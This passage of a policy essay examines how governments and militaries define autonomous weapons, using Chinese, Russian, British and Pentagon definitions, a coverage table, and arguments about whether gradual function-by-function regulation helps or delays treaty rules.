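Much of this argument is about definitions, because a government can accept strict rules if they cover only weapons that nobody has. China's 2018 position paper listed five features of the weapons it covered: they are lethal, act without any human intervention throughout their task, cannot be switched off once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do more than people expected. If a rule applies only to weapons with all five features, a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch.

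Russian papers for the talks have described the weapons as fully autonomous uncrewed systems "other than ordnance". That seems to exclude loitering munitions, since the munition is itself the explosive. British doctrine once reserved "autonomous" for a machine "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition was out of step with those used by most other governments.

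Compare these with definitions that describe what a machine does:

| Weapon or system | Definition limited to full replacement | "Selects and engages targets" | Any delegated targeting function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven proposing targets | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
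| Harpy hunting radars | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Munition searching for trucks | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

A rule that covered only weapons that fully replace human decision-making would apply to almost nothing now in use, because people still set every weapon's aims. Governments that signed it could still buy every weapon in the table.

The middle definition covers weapons that armies have used for decades, which is one reason governments attach exceptions to it. It does not cover software like Maven, so a treaty using this definition would not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab, whatever role AI played in it.

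Broadening the definition to every delegated function would close this gap, but it would also put a drone's lock-on, a ship's gun and a program for sorting photographs under one heading. A single rule for all of them would be either trivial or absurd, so the broader definition makes sense only with different duties for different functions. A rule on sorting software might require it to show what it discarded, while a rule on drone lock-on might limit how far from the target a pilot can use it.

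The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon requires that it select *and* engage targets. If lawmakers replaced "and" with "or", guided missiles and drones with terminal guidance might also count as autonomous, because software completes the engagement after a person has selected the target. The definition would then cover most modern weapons, and the military would have a good reason to demand exemptions.

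Lawmakers also have to decide whether to define autonomous weapons by what they can do or by how armies use them. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens. Just Security reports that the drones had AI that could identify and prioritise targets and keep them flying after they lost the signal. A rule based on capability might cover such drones even though people chose the targets, while a rule based on use would not. But an inspector could not tell from examining a drone how its operators had set it up.

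Newer software also makes the distinction less clear. The agents Davidovic describes work out for themselves how to reach a goal, which comes close to following "higher-level intent". The old British definition, written for machines that did not exist, could soon describe real ones, though so far these agents are mainly in command posts and not inside weapons. Just Security finds it unclear where such agents belong in the Pentagon's categories and suggests that the revised directive should clarify this.

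### Whether the forecast helps regulation or delays it

People who expect machines to take over one function at a time can argue for regulating each function separately. Governments can limit how long a munition may search without first settling whether machines will ever match human judgement. Armies can keep the defences they rely on while accepting tighter rules for weapons used near civilians. The 2023 consensus report supports this approach, since its limits on targets, time and area required no agreement about where the technology was heading.

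Such rules are also easier to revise. If interceptor drones prove safe, states could relax the rules for them without permitting the same software to attack trucks. Under a treaty against "killer robots" in general, governments could make that distinction only by arguing about the definition.

Governments can also use the forecast that full autonomy is far off as an excuse to wait, arguing that there is nothing to regulate yet. Russia made a version of this argument in 2017, when it told the CCW experts that the main problem in their discussion was the lack of working examples. Russia reportedly had a working example, the V2U, by 2025.

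Gradual change makes it easier to delay new rules. Governments do not hold a summit because a drone can keep its lock for 2 km instead of 1 km. Each added function looks like a small improvement to a weapon that is already legal, and once troops depend on it, their government will want any new treaty to permit it. A flexible standard does little to prevent this, because officials can call whatever human judgement remains "appropriate". William Bender, a retired US Air Force general who favours oversight by Congress, already describes the challenge as "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as AI improves.

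The timetable adds some weight to this criticism. In 2023 the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding instrument by 2026. The experts now have until late 2028 to produce a text, and ratifying any treaty would take longer. If the Ukrainian developer Walrus is right that pilotless drones will spread by about autumn 2027, governments will be writing rules for weapons their armies have already used for a year or more.

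The forecast probably does not cause much of the delay. The United States and Russia have military reasons to avoid binding limits, whatever they expect machines to do. Hill and Gerras's forecast gives governments an even stronger reason to refuse, because a country that bound itself would expect to lose. A forecast of partial delegation also implies that the important changes are happening now, in tracking, ranking and terminal guidance.

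When critics ask who checks the 1,000 targets that software proposed in a day, an official avoids the question by replying that humans will always be in the loop. That reply would be much harder to give if the rules specified the function a human must perform, the information the approver must have and the time allowed for each check.
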